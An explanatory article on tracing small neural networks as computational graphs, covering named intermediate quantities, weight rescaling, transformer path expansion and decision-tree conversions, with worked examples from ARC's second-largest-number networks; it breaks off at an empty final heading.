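# Small neural networks as computational graphs that people can trace step by step

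## What a neural network computes and what a computational graph records

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The input numbers may represent the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and the output numbers are usually scores for the possible answers. A training procedure adjusts the constants used in these steps over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The people who build a network know every operation in it but may still not know why those operations lead to a right answer.

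A computational graph is a diagram of such a calculation. Each node holds one intermediate quantity, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from one node to another when the second value depends directly on the first. Any network can be drawn this way, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally, want a graph that a person can follow from input to output, knowing what the number at each step stands for. Small networks are the natural place to attempt this, though even they are hard to trace.

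### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes a neuron as a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, the weight, then sums the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Most neurons also add a bias, a constant that shifts the sum up or down. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a row of neurons that share the same inputs. If x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights with one row per neuron, and b the list of biases, then one formula covers the whole layer:

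$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

The numbers in h become the inputs of the next layer. Without the ReLU, the next layer would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The final layer usually has no ReLU. In a network that chooses among several answers, the final layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each answer, and the answer with the largest logit is the network's choice. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

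*Backpropagation*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has an example small enough to work out mentally. Two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, feed two neurons without biases. Neuron h₁ has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. Neuron h₂ has weights 0 and 1, so its value is 2. The output is 2h₁ − h₂ = −2.

That calculation contains two kinds of zero. The weight from x₁ to h₂ is fixed at zero, so the graph has no edge there on any input. The value of h₁ is zero only for this input; if the inputs were swapped, h₁ and the output would both be 1. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, while activation sparsity means that few neurons are nonzero on any one input. Ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero, which makes the network dense.

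Goldberg defines a computation graph as a directed graph without loops, and the absence of loops is what makes the calculation possible to order. His example is (a·b + 1)·(a·b + 2). The product a·b is a single node with two outgoing arrows, so the calculation needs it only once. The forward algorithm begins by putting the nodes in topological order, meaning that every node comes after all the nodes that point to it. It then goes down the list, and at each node i it applies that node's operation to the stored values of its predecessors a₁, …, aₘ:

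$$v(i) = f_i\big(v(a_1), \ldots, v(a_m)\big)$$

With a = 2 and b = 3, the stored values are 6, then 7 and 8, then 56. A forward pass is one run of the algorithm from input to output. Tracing is following the same procedure by hand or by eye.

### Networks with loops

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, and its neurons receive their own earlier values as inputs. Drawn directly, the network contains a cycle, so its graph has no topological order. Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* explains how to remove the cycle by unrolling the network, which means drawing a copy of the neurons for each time step, with arrows running only from each step to the next. The copies share the same weights, and the resulting graph has no cycles.

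ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, contains recurrent networks whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Starting from h₀ = 0, they compute

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

where xₜ is the number that arrives at step t and n is the length of the sequence. For a sequence of two numbers the second-largest is simply the smaller one, and ARC constructed by hand a two-neuron network that solves this case perfectly. With A and B as names for the neurons, each step replaces A with ReLU(x − A + B) and B with ReLU(−x + A − B). The logit for position 0 is A − B, and the logit for position 1 is B − A.

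For the sequence 5, 3, A is 5 and B is 0 after the first step. After the second, A is ReLU(3 − 5 + 0) = 0 and B is ReLU(−3 + 5 − 0) = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks position 1, the position of the 3. This works for any pair because after the first step A holds ReLU(x₀) and B holds ReLU(−x₀), so A − B equals x₀ whatever its sign. After the second step, A holds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀ (zero if it does not), and B holds the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁.

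The unrolled graph has 8 nodes and 12 edges, counting one node for each input, each neuron at each step and each logit. Every node has a meaning and the graph is exactly the network, but the task is so simple that it hardly needs a neural network. Unrolling also makes graphs grow quickly. A network of the same design with 16 neurons, reading ten numbers, has only 432 weights, but its unrolled graph has 180 nodes and, if no weight is zero, 2,624 edges.

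### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the parts of this architecture. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors start the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Its coordinates are called residual channels. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value at every position. To score how well one position's query matches another position's key, the head multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. Softmax turns the scores into proportions.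 The head mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mix by another table of weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of a layer of neurons like the one in the formula above, followed by a second table of weights that brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors to control their size. At the end, a last table of weights turns the residual stream into logits, one for each token that could come next.

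Layers only add to the residual stream, so its final value is the starting vector plus the sum of the layers' contributions. This makes the computation easier to break into parts. Attention makes the graph harder to draw because the proportions in an attention head are computed from the input and need their own nodes, while the weights of a ReLU layer are fixed and can be placed on the edges.

### Why having the graph is not enough

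*DOF* (2024), a paper on computing derivatives of networks, notes that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the software libraries in which people write most networks, all describe models as computation graphs. *Automatic Differentiation from Scratch* (2026) traces PyTorch's calculation of (2x₁ + x₂)². The library stores one node for the inner sum, with the value 5, and one for the square, with the value 25, and attaches to each the rule for its derivative. Training depends on these records, even if no person can read them, because the library works backwards through them to calculate how a change in each weight would change the error.

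*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, by Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, presented a tool for drawing TensorFlow's graphs, in which the nodes are operations and the edges are whole arrays of numbers. Ordinary graph-drawing software gave a cluttered picture even of a linear model, TensorFlow's simplest example. The node labels come from the programmer's code, and many users kept renaming nodes until the picture matched how they already thought of the model. A label like "weights" shows where in the program an array came from, but not what any number in it means.

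*Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) describes a later Google tool and shows it on an even larger graph, that of MobileBert, a compact language model with almost 2,000 nodes. Li and Jin judged that graph almost impossible to understand without grouping the nodes by layer. Engineers use such pictures to check a model's architecture or to find where a conversion between formats went wrong, and a grouped graph is enough for those tasks.

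Each of those 2,000 nodes is an operation on a whole array, but a graph of the same network can be much more detailed. The small classifier of clothing images in Dive into Deep Learning has 784 inputs, 256 neurons and 10 outputs. With one node for each input, neuron and output, its graph has 1,050 nodes and 203,264 edges. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than two days to process a single image. They would get the right logits but learn almost nothing about why one of them was the largest.

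### Neurons that mean several things

Fewer edges would shorten the trace but would not explain what the neurons' values mean. Often a neuron does not stand for one recognisable property of the input. A polysemantic neuron becomes active for several unrelated things; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. No short name fits that neuron, and a person tracing the graph cannot tell from a list of its triggers which of them its current value reflects.

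The best-known explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them using a ReLU. A feature here is a property of the input that the network could represent, and the experimenters controlled how often each one was present. When all the features were usually present, the network represented each of the two most important ones in its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

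Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, the readings for the absent features should be 0, but they are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along each of the two far directions. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. This works as long as features rarely occur together. When several do, their errors add up and the network's output no longer reliably shows which features are present.

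Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can also compute with superposed features, using the absolute value function as their example. From this they conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. If so, a graph with one node for each meaningful feature may need more nodes than the network has neurons.

It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks, where polysemantic neurons do occur but their cause is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise beyond their toy models. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

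Residual channels are even less likely than neurons to represent features we can name. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage features to line up with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such favoured coordinates. If we mixed all the channels with an invertible linear transformation and undid the mixing in the weights that read from them, the channels would be entirely different but the network's outputs would be identical.

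### Small, named and faithful

A graph worth tracing has to meet three requirements. It should be small enough that a person can work out the model's output for a given input unaided, a property called simulatability. Its nodes should be named quantities whose meanings someone can check, such as "largest input so far". It should also be faithful, which means computing its answer the way the original network does, not just giving the same answer.

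The complete graph of a trained network is faithful by construction, but it is usually large and lacks names for its nodes. Researchers who want a smaller graph often look for a circuit, the part of the network's graph that they believe carries out a particular task. A basic tool for this is ablation, which replaces a node's value with zero or with its average to see what depends on it. Barez and colleagues warn that circuits may capture only a subset of the underlying computation, which would make the smaller graph less faithful. Splitting polysemantic neurons into separate features makes the nodes easier to name but adds more of them.

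The conflict already appears in ARC's 432-weight network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC could say approximately what five of its 16 neurons hold. One holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none of those earlier numbers is positive), and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the remaining eleven have too many substantial connections for the same method to work. ARC then extended the pattern of the five to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. Its named quantities include, for each position, the largest of the numbers at all the other positions.

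ARC does not count the trained network as understood, and the largest network it says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its strict standard for understanding is being able to calculate, from the weights, how often the network will be right. A person could trace a graph without being able to do this. But one of the gaps ARC reports also matters for tracing. ARC found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's neurons, so the readable graph is of the hand-built network, not the trained one.

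## Rewriting a network as a graph without changing its output

The two-neuron network that ARC built by hand to compare two numbers has no such gap, because the readable graph and the network are the same thing. Given x₀ and then x₁, it has to pick the position of the smaller number. It has ten weights. Each new number reaches neuron A with weight 1 and neuron B with weight −1. From one step to the next, each neuron receives its own old value with weight −1 and the other neuron's with weight 1. Logit 0 adds A and subtracts B, and logit 1 does the opposite. Unrolling the network over its two steps gives eight quantities, and each has an exact name:

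| Node | Named quantity | Formula | Input 3, 5 | Input −1, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | first number | given | 3 | −1 |
| x₁ | second number | given | 5 | −4 |
| A₁ | positive part of x₀ | ReLU(x₀) | 3 | 0 |
| B₁ | negative part of x₀ | ReLU(−x₀) | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ | amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀ | ReLU(x₁ − A₁ + B₁) | 2 | 0 |
| B₂ | amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁ | ReLU(−x₁ + A₁ − B₁) | 0 | 3 |
| logit 0 | score for position 0 | A₂ − B₂ | 2 | −3 |
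| logit 1 | score for position 1 | B₂ − A₂ | −2 | 3 |

For the input (3, 5), the larger logit belongs to position 0, which holds the 3. For (−1, −4), it belongs to position 1, which holds the −4.

Ablating B₁ shows its purpose. On the input −4, −1, the intact network correctly picks position 0 because B₁ = 4 keeps the size of −4, which the ReLU in A₁ discards. With B₁ set to zero, the second step compares −1 with 0 instead of with −4, and the network picks position 1.

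A forward pass through these 8 nodes takes 12 multiplications (one per edge), 6 additions (two each for A₂ and B₂, one for each logit) and 4 ReLUs. The 12 edges need only 10 weights because both steps use the same two input weights. Since every weight is 1 or −1, a person tracing the graph only adds and subtracts.

### Choosing what counts as a node

Those 8 nodes are one choice among several. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that any model has many equivalent graphs, which differ in how much detail they include. In the most detailed graph, each node is a single addition, multiplication or nonlinear step. A coarser graph of a transformer would naturally use attention heads and MLP layers as nodes.

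If we give each input and each single operation in the two-number network its own node, the graph has 24 nodes and 28 edges. It leaves nothing out, but the extra nodes are steps inside a sum, such as "−1 times A₁", and naming them adds no information. We also have to choose an order of addition, which doesn't affect the result (apart from rounding errors on a computer). If we instead treat A and B as one vector and the two logits as another, the graph has only 5 nodes and 4 edges. This smaller graph shows that the network stores something about x₀ before x₁ arrives, but every recurrent network of this design has the same graph for two inputs, regardless of its weights or what it computes.

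The range of possible node counts is much wider for larger networks. The clothing classifier from the previous section has 3 nodes if each layer is a node, 1,050 if each input, neuron and output is, and more than 400,000 if each single operation is. All three graphs compute the network's output exactly. The smallest has so few nodes because it doesn't show the weights, which are all inside the operations that connect one vector to the next.

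After choosing the nodes, we still have to choose the edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that the edges have to be faithful to the model's computation, but that this does not fully determine them. More than one choice is possible because each layer's output is added to the residual stream, so a head in the ninth layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. We can draw that as one edge from the stream, or as a separate edge from each earlier component.

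A graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can have hundreds of edges or tens of thousands, depending on how we draw it. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer. Suppose each node holds the vectors that one component produces, and the residual stream gets a new node every time an attention or MLP layer adds to it. That graph has 182 nodes and 337 edges. If we remove the residual stream's nodes and connect each component directly to every later one that reads its output, the graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. Drawing separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values raises the number of edges to 32,491, close to the 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues give for the model.

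The 337-edge graph is easier to draw, but it cannot show whether one particular head uses another's output, because everything passes through the same vector. In the larger graph, each of these dependencies has its own edge, which a researcher can cut to see what happens. Researchers can also give every neuron or every token position its own node, which makes the graph larger still.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, formalize these changes of level with string diagrams, a notation from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. In a string diagram, quantities sit on the wires and operations sit in boxes, the reverse of a computational graph. To see more detail, a person can replace a box with a diagram of its contents. The paper also stresses that drawing a network this way does not make it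 interpretable, because its neurons may still mean nothing to us. The same is true of ordinary graphs. An interpretation is a separate mapping, which might first link a wire to the concept "brightness" and then link the wire's values 0 and 1 to "dark" and "bright". The "Named quantity" column in the table above is a mapping of the first kind, and no choice of nodes and edges would have produced it.

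### Changing the weights but not the output

We can also keep the graph's shape and alter its weights. Consider a layer of neurons and the weights that read from it. If neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, the layer contributes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

to whatever comes next. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter, so we can renumber the neurons freely as long as each keeps its own weights. For a layer of d neurons there are d! orderings, which for the classifier's 256 neurons is a number with 507 digits. A label like "neuron 4" therefore carries no information about what the neuron does, and neuron 4 in one trained network has no reason to match neuron 4 in another. Reordering can still help a reader, for example by placing neurons that exchange values next to each other.

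The second change relies on the ReLU's positive homogeneity, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states as ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any α > 0. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α, its value scales by the same factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. We can choose α separately for each neuron. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped functions, as examples of nonlinear functions for which this rescaling fails.

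Rescaling can make a simple network look complicated. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of A by 2.5 and those of B by 0.4 in the two-number network, and divide their outgoing weights to match. The weights from the input, between the neurons and to the logits are then, in that order,

$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5\\-0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&6.25\\0.16&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&-2.5\\-0.4&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

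The weight from each neuron to itself stays at −1 because it is both incoming and outgoing. For the input (3, 5), A holds 7.5 after the first step and 5 after the second, B holds 0 after both, and the logits are 2 and −2, as before. The network still computes the same function and its graph still has 8 nodes and 12 edges, but few people would guess from these weights that it subtracts one number from another.

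In this version, one connection between the neurons looks nearly forty times as strong as the other, although the two are equal in the original. This could mislead anyone who judges connections by the size of their weights. Someone who deleted every weight smaller than 0.2 would remove only the 0.16. Both logits would then be zero on the input 5, 3, and the network would give no answer.

To undo the rescaling, we choose each neuron's factor so that its input weight becomes 1 or −1. ARC calls this standardizing the model and did it to its trained two-neuron network before analysing it. In the example above, it recovers the original weights exactly, and A₁ goes from "2.5 times the positive part of x₀" back to "the positive part of x₀". A trained network usually comes out less tidy, because one factor per neuron lets us set only one weight per neuron to a round number. In a two-neuron network,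 the other eight weights take whatever values those factors give them. Rescaling also can't turn a nonzero weight into zero, so it never removes an edge.

Other changes alter the size of the graph. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a study of networks that compute the same function in different ways, uses two of them. One duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The other adds a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Duplicating A in the two-number network gives a graph of 10 nodes and 21 edges with the same logits on every input. A neuron of the second kind could hold a value that is easy to name, such as the positive part of the latest number, and have no effect on the answer. So a correct name for a node is no evidence that the network uses it. Reversing these changes, by merging the copies or deleting the neuron with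 zero outgoing weights, makes a graph smaller without changing the output, but only in networks that have such neurons.

The same study describes a third change that preserves the output only on the data at hand. Input weights can change freely in any direction in which the data never vary. If the corner pixel is black (zero) in every image, removing all the edges from that pixel leaves the network's output the same for every image in the collection, but may change it for a new image with a bright corner. Anyone who calls a rewriting exact therefore has to specify the inputs on which it is exact.

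### Expanding a transformer into paths

The residual stream also permits a more radical rewriting, in which the layers disappear altogether. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked it out for simplified transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers, biases or layer normalisation. Take two layers with one head each, and hold the attention proportions at the values they have on some particular input. Each head is then a linear operation; call them H₁ and H₂. Each layer leaves the stream as it was and adds its head's output, which we can write as (1 + H). If E turns tokens into vectors and U turns the final stream into logits, the network computes

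$$U(1+H_2)(1+H_1)E = UE + UH_1E + UH_2E + UH_2H_1E$$

The left side has one factor for each layer, and the right side has one term for each route from the tokens to the logits: bypassing both heads, through only the first, through only the second, or through both in turn. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion.

Every term in the expansion begins with tokens and ends with logits, both of which have obvious meanings. The residual channels, which do not, no longer appear in the description. In a one-layer model, the expansion reduces each head to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the score that determines how much the current token attends to each earlier token. The other gives how much attending to an earlier token changes the logit of each possible next token.

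Writing the heads in this form exposed a kind of mistake that these models cannot avoid. Let a be an earlier token, b the current one and c a candidate for the next. The effect of one head then has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

so the current token can change how much the head copies from a, but not which next tokens a favours. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues report seeing such errors often. It would be hard to find them by looking at the original weights, where the table linking "keep" to "bay" exists only as a product of several others.

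But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where we know how it works but can't keep all its contents in mind.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With h heads in each layer, every additional layer multiplies the number of paths by h + 1, because each existing path can pass through any one of the new heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, one layer gives 13 paths and two give 169. A 12-layer model has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, although it has only 144 heads.

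These paths cover only the routes to the logits. The attention proportions need a separate expansion because they vary with the input. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, both computed from the residual stream, so it has one term for every pair of paths. In the second layer of the 12-head model, this gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each head's scores.

An exact expansion into paths has to stop at each MLP layer and start new paths from its output, because a ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) handles MLP layers this way when translating transformers into programs. Before any simplification, the length of these programs grows exponentially with the transformer's depth.

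Elhage and colleagues found that in small two-layer models, the paths that pass through two heads in succession tend not to matter much. With 12 heads per layer, these make up 144 of the 169 paths. Dropping them would leave 25, few enough for a person to list, but the graph would no longer match the network exactly.

### Expanding a ReLU network into a decision tree

Networks built from ReLUs can also be rewritten exactly in a different way. For any input, each ReLU is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the outputs are weighted sums of the inputs. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

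A decision tree can represent a ReLU network. Each branching point tests whether one neuron's sum is positive (on) or not (off), and each leaf holds the linear formula for the on/off pattern that leads to it. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that turns a network with n neurons into a tree of depth n. Each test has two outcomes, so there are up to 2ⁿ patterns.

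The unrolled two-number network has 4 ReLUs, so it has at most 16 on/off patterns. Ignoring ties, only 4 occur, because A₁ and B₁ are never on together, and neither are A₂ and B₂. The tree first tests whether x₀ is positive and then, on either branch, whether x₁ is greater than x₀.

The number of on/off patterns that can occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. A layer of 32 neurons can therefore produce at most 529 patterns, compared with 2³², or over four billion, if every combination were possible. The method in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact by checking at each branching point whether both sides can still be reached, and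 creating a branch only if they can. For a given number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of the tree then grows only polynomially with the width of the widest layer.

The smallest example has one hidden neuron, which computes h = ReLU(x₁), and three output scores: 0.001, 0 and h. If x₁ is zero or negative, h is 0 and the first score is highest. If x₁ is positive, the tree also tests whether x₁ is above 0.001, because only then is the third score highest. Two of the tree's three leaves give the same answer, so a person could shorten it further to one test, whether x₁ exceeds 0.001.

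Chang and colleagues converted controllers for two standard simulated tasks into trees, each in under a minute. One task is driving an underpowered car up a hill, and the other is balancing a pole on a cart. Using the trees sped up software verification that the car would reach the top by a factor of up to 21, and verification of the pole-balancing controllers by a factor of up to two. The car task has only two inputs and the pole task only four, yet the trees already grew faster for the pole task. The upper bound on the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it does little to rule out very large trees when there are hundreds of inputs.

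The clothing classifier has 784 inputs and 256 ReLUs, so it has at most 2²⁵⁶ on/off patterns, about 10⁷⁷. Tracing one image means following only one path through the tree, but this takes slightly more work than tracing it through the network. Each test is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, so the 256 tests take 200,704 multiplications, as many as the network's first layer. The formula at the leaf takes another 7,840, while the network needs only 2,560 to compute its outputs from its neurons.

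In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) built an exact conversion that also covers recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, because each test combines many inputs, and that the conversion can still have trouble scaling to more complex tasks such as image recognition. They use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to the output, so nobody has to read the tree itself. This gives a short and correct answer to a narrower question.

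### Where the length comes from

Both expansions grow because they undo the sharing of intermediate results. In a network, a neuron computes its value once and every later neuron can use it. A tree has to repeat the test for that neuron on every branch where the outcome is still undecided, and path expansion has to write out a head's contribution again for each route that passes through it. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that sharing lets M neurons represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share the neurons' weights. A person can understand each piece of the expanded form separately, but the whole is larger than the original network.

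An exact graph is easy to get at any level of detail, but only some networks have a short one. The two-number network does, because its logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ in all four regions of its tree. The ReLUs cancel, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, so a graph of 4 nodes and 4 edges gives the right logits on every input. However, this graph is not faithful to the network's intermediate steps, because it omits the positive and negative parts of x₀, which the network does compute. In most trained networks the ReLUs do not cancel like this. Once we have merged duplicate neurons and deleted idle ones, making the graph much shorter usually means leaving out something that affects the output, so whoever draws the graph has to decide how much error to accept.

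## What it takes to name an intermediate quantity, and how complete the names must be

ARC's 432-weight network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers has a neuron that becomes active when the latest number is positive and larger than all the earlier ones. That description is close to correct, and anyone could check it by running the network on a few hundred sequences. More precisely, the neuron's value is roughly the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum.

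A formula name gives a node's value, exactly or approximately, in terms of the inputs or other named nodes, while a label gives only the inputs on which the node is active. Suppose a neuron computes how far the next number exceeds the maximum so far, and the network adds this value to the old maximum to get the new one. If the maximum so far is 3, the neuron's value is 2 when the next number is 5, and 47 when the next number is 50. The label "new maximum" is true in both cases, so a person who has only the label can't work out whether to add 2 or 47 and can't continue the trace.

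Anyone who has a node's formula can work out its label, because the node is active wherever the formula is above zero. Working out the formula from the label takes more information. Labels are easier to find, though, because a researcher can look at which inputs activate the node without working through any weights. The researcher can then use the label to predict whether a new input will activate the node.

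### Labels in Hinton's family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained one of the first networks whose hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) turned out to have recognisable meanings. His data described an English and an Italian family, each with 12 people and the same shape of family tree. Given a person and one of 12 relations, such as "aunt" or "nephew", the network had to produce the person who stood in that relation to them.

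According to cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a modern re-implementation, the hidden neurons came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the input. Training produced these representations because they help with the task. An English person's relatives in this data are all English, so a network that represents nationality can rule out half the possible answers.

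These labels make it plausible that the network learned something about families and did not just memorise a list, but they are not enough for a trace. Suppose the question is who someone's nephew is, and the nephew has a sister. The siblings have the same nationality, generation and branch, so all three labels fit both of them. Some other quantity in the network has to distinguish the nephew from his sister, and until somebody names it, a person tracing the graph can only narrow the answer down to the two of them.

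### Deriving formulas from weights

Formula names for trained neurons are rarer. The 432-weight network has some, and we can derive them from its weights with a little algebra. Each node here is one neuron at one step. ARC began by rescaling the neurons and then noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. Write n₂ and n₄ for their old values and x for the latest number. Their new values are approximately

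$$n_2' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)$$

The sum n₂ + n₄ is always the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. This is true at the start, when both neurons are zero. If it is true before x arrives, when the sum is M, then neuron 2 takes the value M, since M is never negative, and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − M). Because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, neuron 4 equals max(x, M) − M, which is the increase in the maximum that x brings. The new sum is therefore max(x, M), so the claim remains true after every step. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the increase due to the latest one.

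If the sequence begins 3, 5, 2, then after the first number neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 3. After the second, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 5 − 3 = 2. After the third, neuron 2 holds 3 + 2 = 5, and neuron 4 holds ReLU(2 − 5) = 0 because 2 is not a new maximum.

With these two names in place, we can read off two more. Neurons 6 and 7 each subtract the latest number from something that neurons 2 and 4 already hold:

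$$n_6' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x), \qquad n_7' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)$$

Neuron 7 compares x with M, so it holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 compares x with n₂ alone, which is always one step behind and so leaves out the number just before x. Neuron 6 therefore holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest of the others, not counting the second-latest.

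Neuron 1 combines all four:

$$n_1' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x)$$

Let p be the number just before x, and let L be the largest number up to and including p, excluding the one just before p (or zero if none of the included numbers is positive). Before x arrives, n₂ + n₄ is M, n₆ is L − p and n₇ is M − p. The combination is M + (L − p) − (M − p) = L, so neuron 1 becomes ReLU(L − x). This is how far x falls below the largest earlier number, excluding the one two places back.

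| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows why a network that finds the second-largest number would compute these quantities. Adding the latest number, 2, back to neurons 6, 7 and 1 gives 3, 5 and 5. These are, respectively, the largest number without the 5, the largest of all three, and the largest without the 3. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the maximum, and the lowered value is then the second-largest number. Here only leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum, so the second-largest number is 3. ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network does the same for all ten positions.

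### Why the other eleven neurons resist

These derivations worked because each new neuron took its input only from neurons that already had names (or, for 2 and 4, from each other), and because the sum inside its ReLU simplified to a difference between two familiar quantities. Most of the other eleven neurons have substantial weights from many neurons, including unnamed ones, so there is no obvious place to start. We can always write down the weighted sum that such a neuron computes, but a useful name has to be shorter than the calculation it replaces, and a sum of a dozen or more terms with coefficients that aren't round numbers just repeats the weights.

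The formulas above also use exactly 1, −1 or 0 for weights that are only close to these values. Suppose the weights into neuron 2 are 0.98 instead of 1 (a made-up figure), the first number is 2, and the next eight are small. The stored maximum shrinks by 2% at every step and has fallen to 1.70 when the tenth number arrives. If the tenth number is 1.8, neuron 4 becomes active as if a new maximum had arrived, although 1.8 is the second-largest number and its position is the right answer.

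Errors also accumulate when one named quantity depends on others. Neuron 1 depends on a cancellation among four other values, so if each of those is off by 0.05, neuron 1 can be off by 0.2. That is a large error for this task, because ARC tests the network on numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the second- and third-largest of ten such numbers are only about 0.35 apart on average. ARC did not quantify the approximation errors in its analysis, but reports that they matter more for the more complex neurons.

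### Labels for single weights

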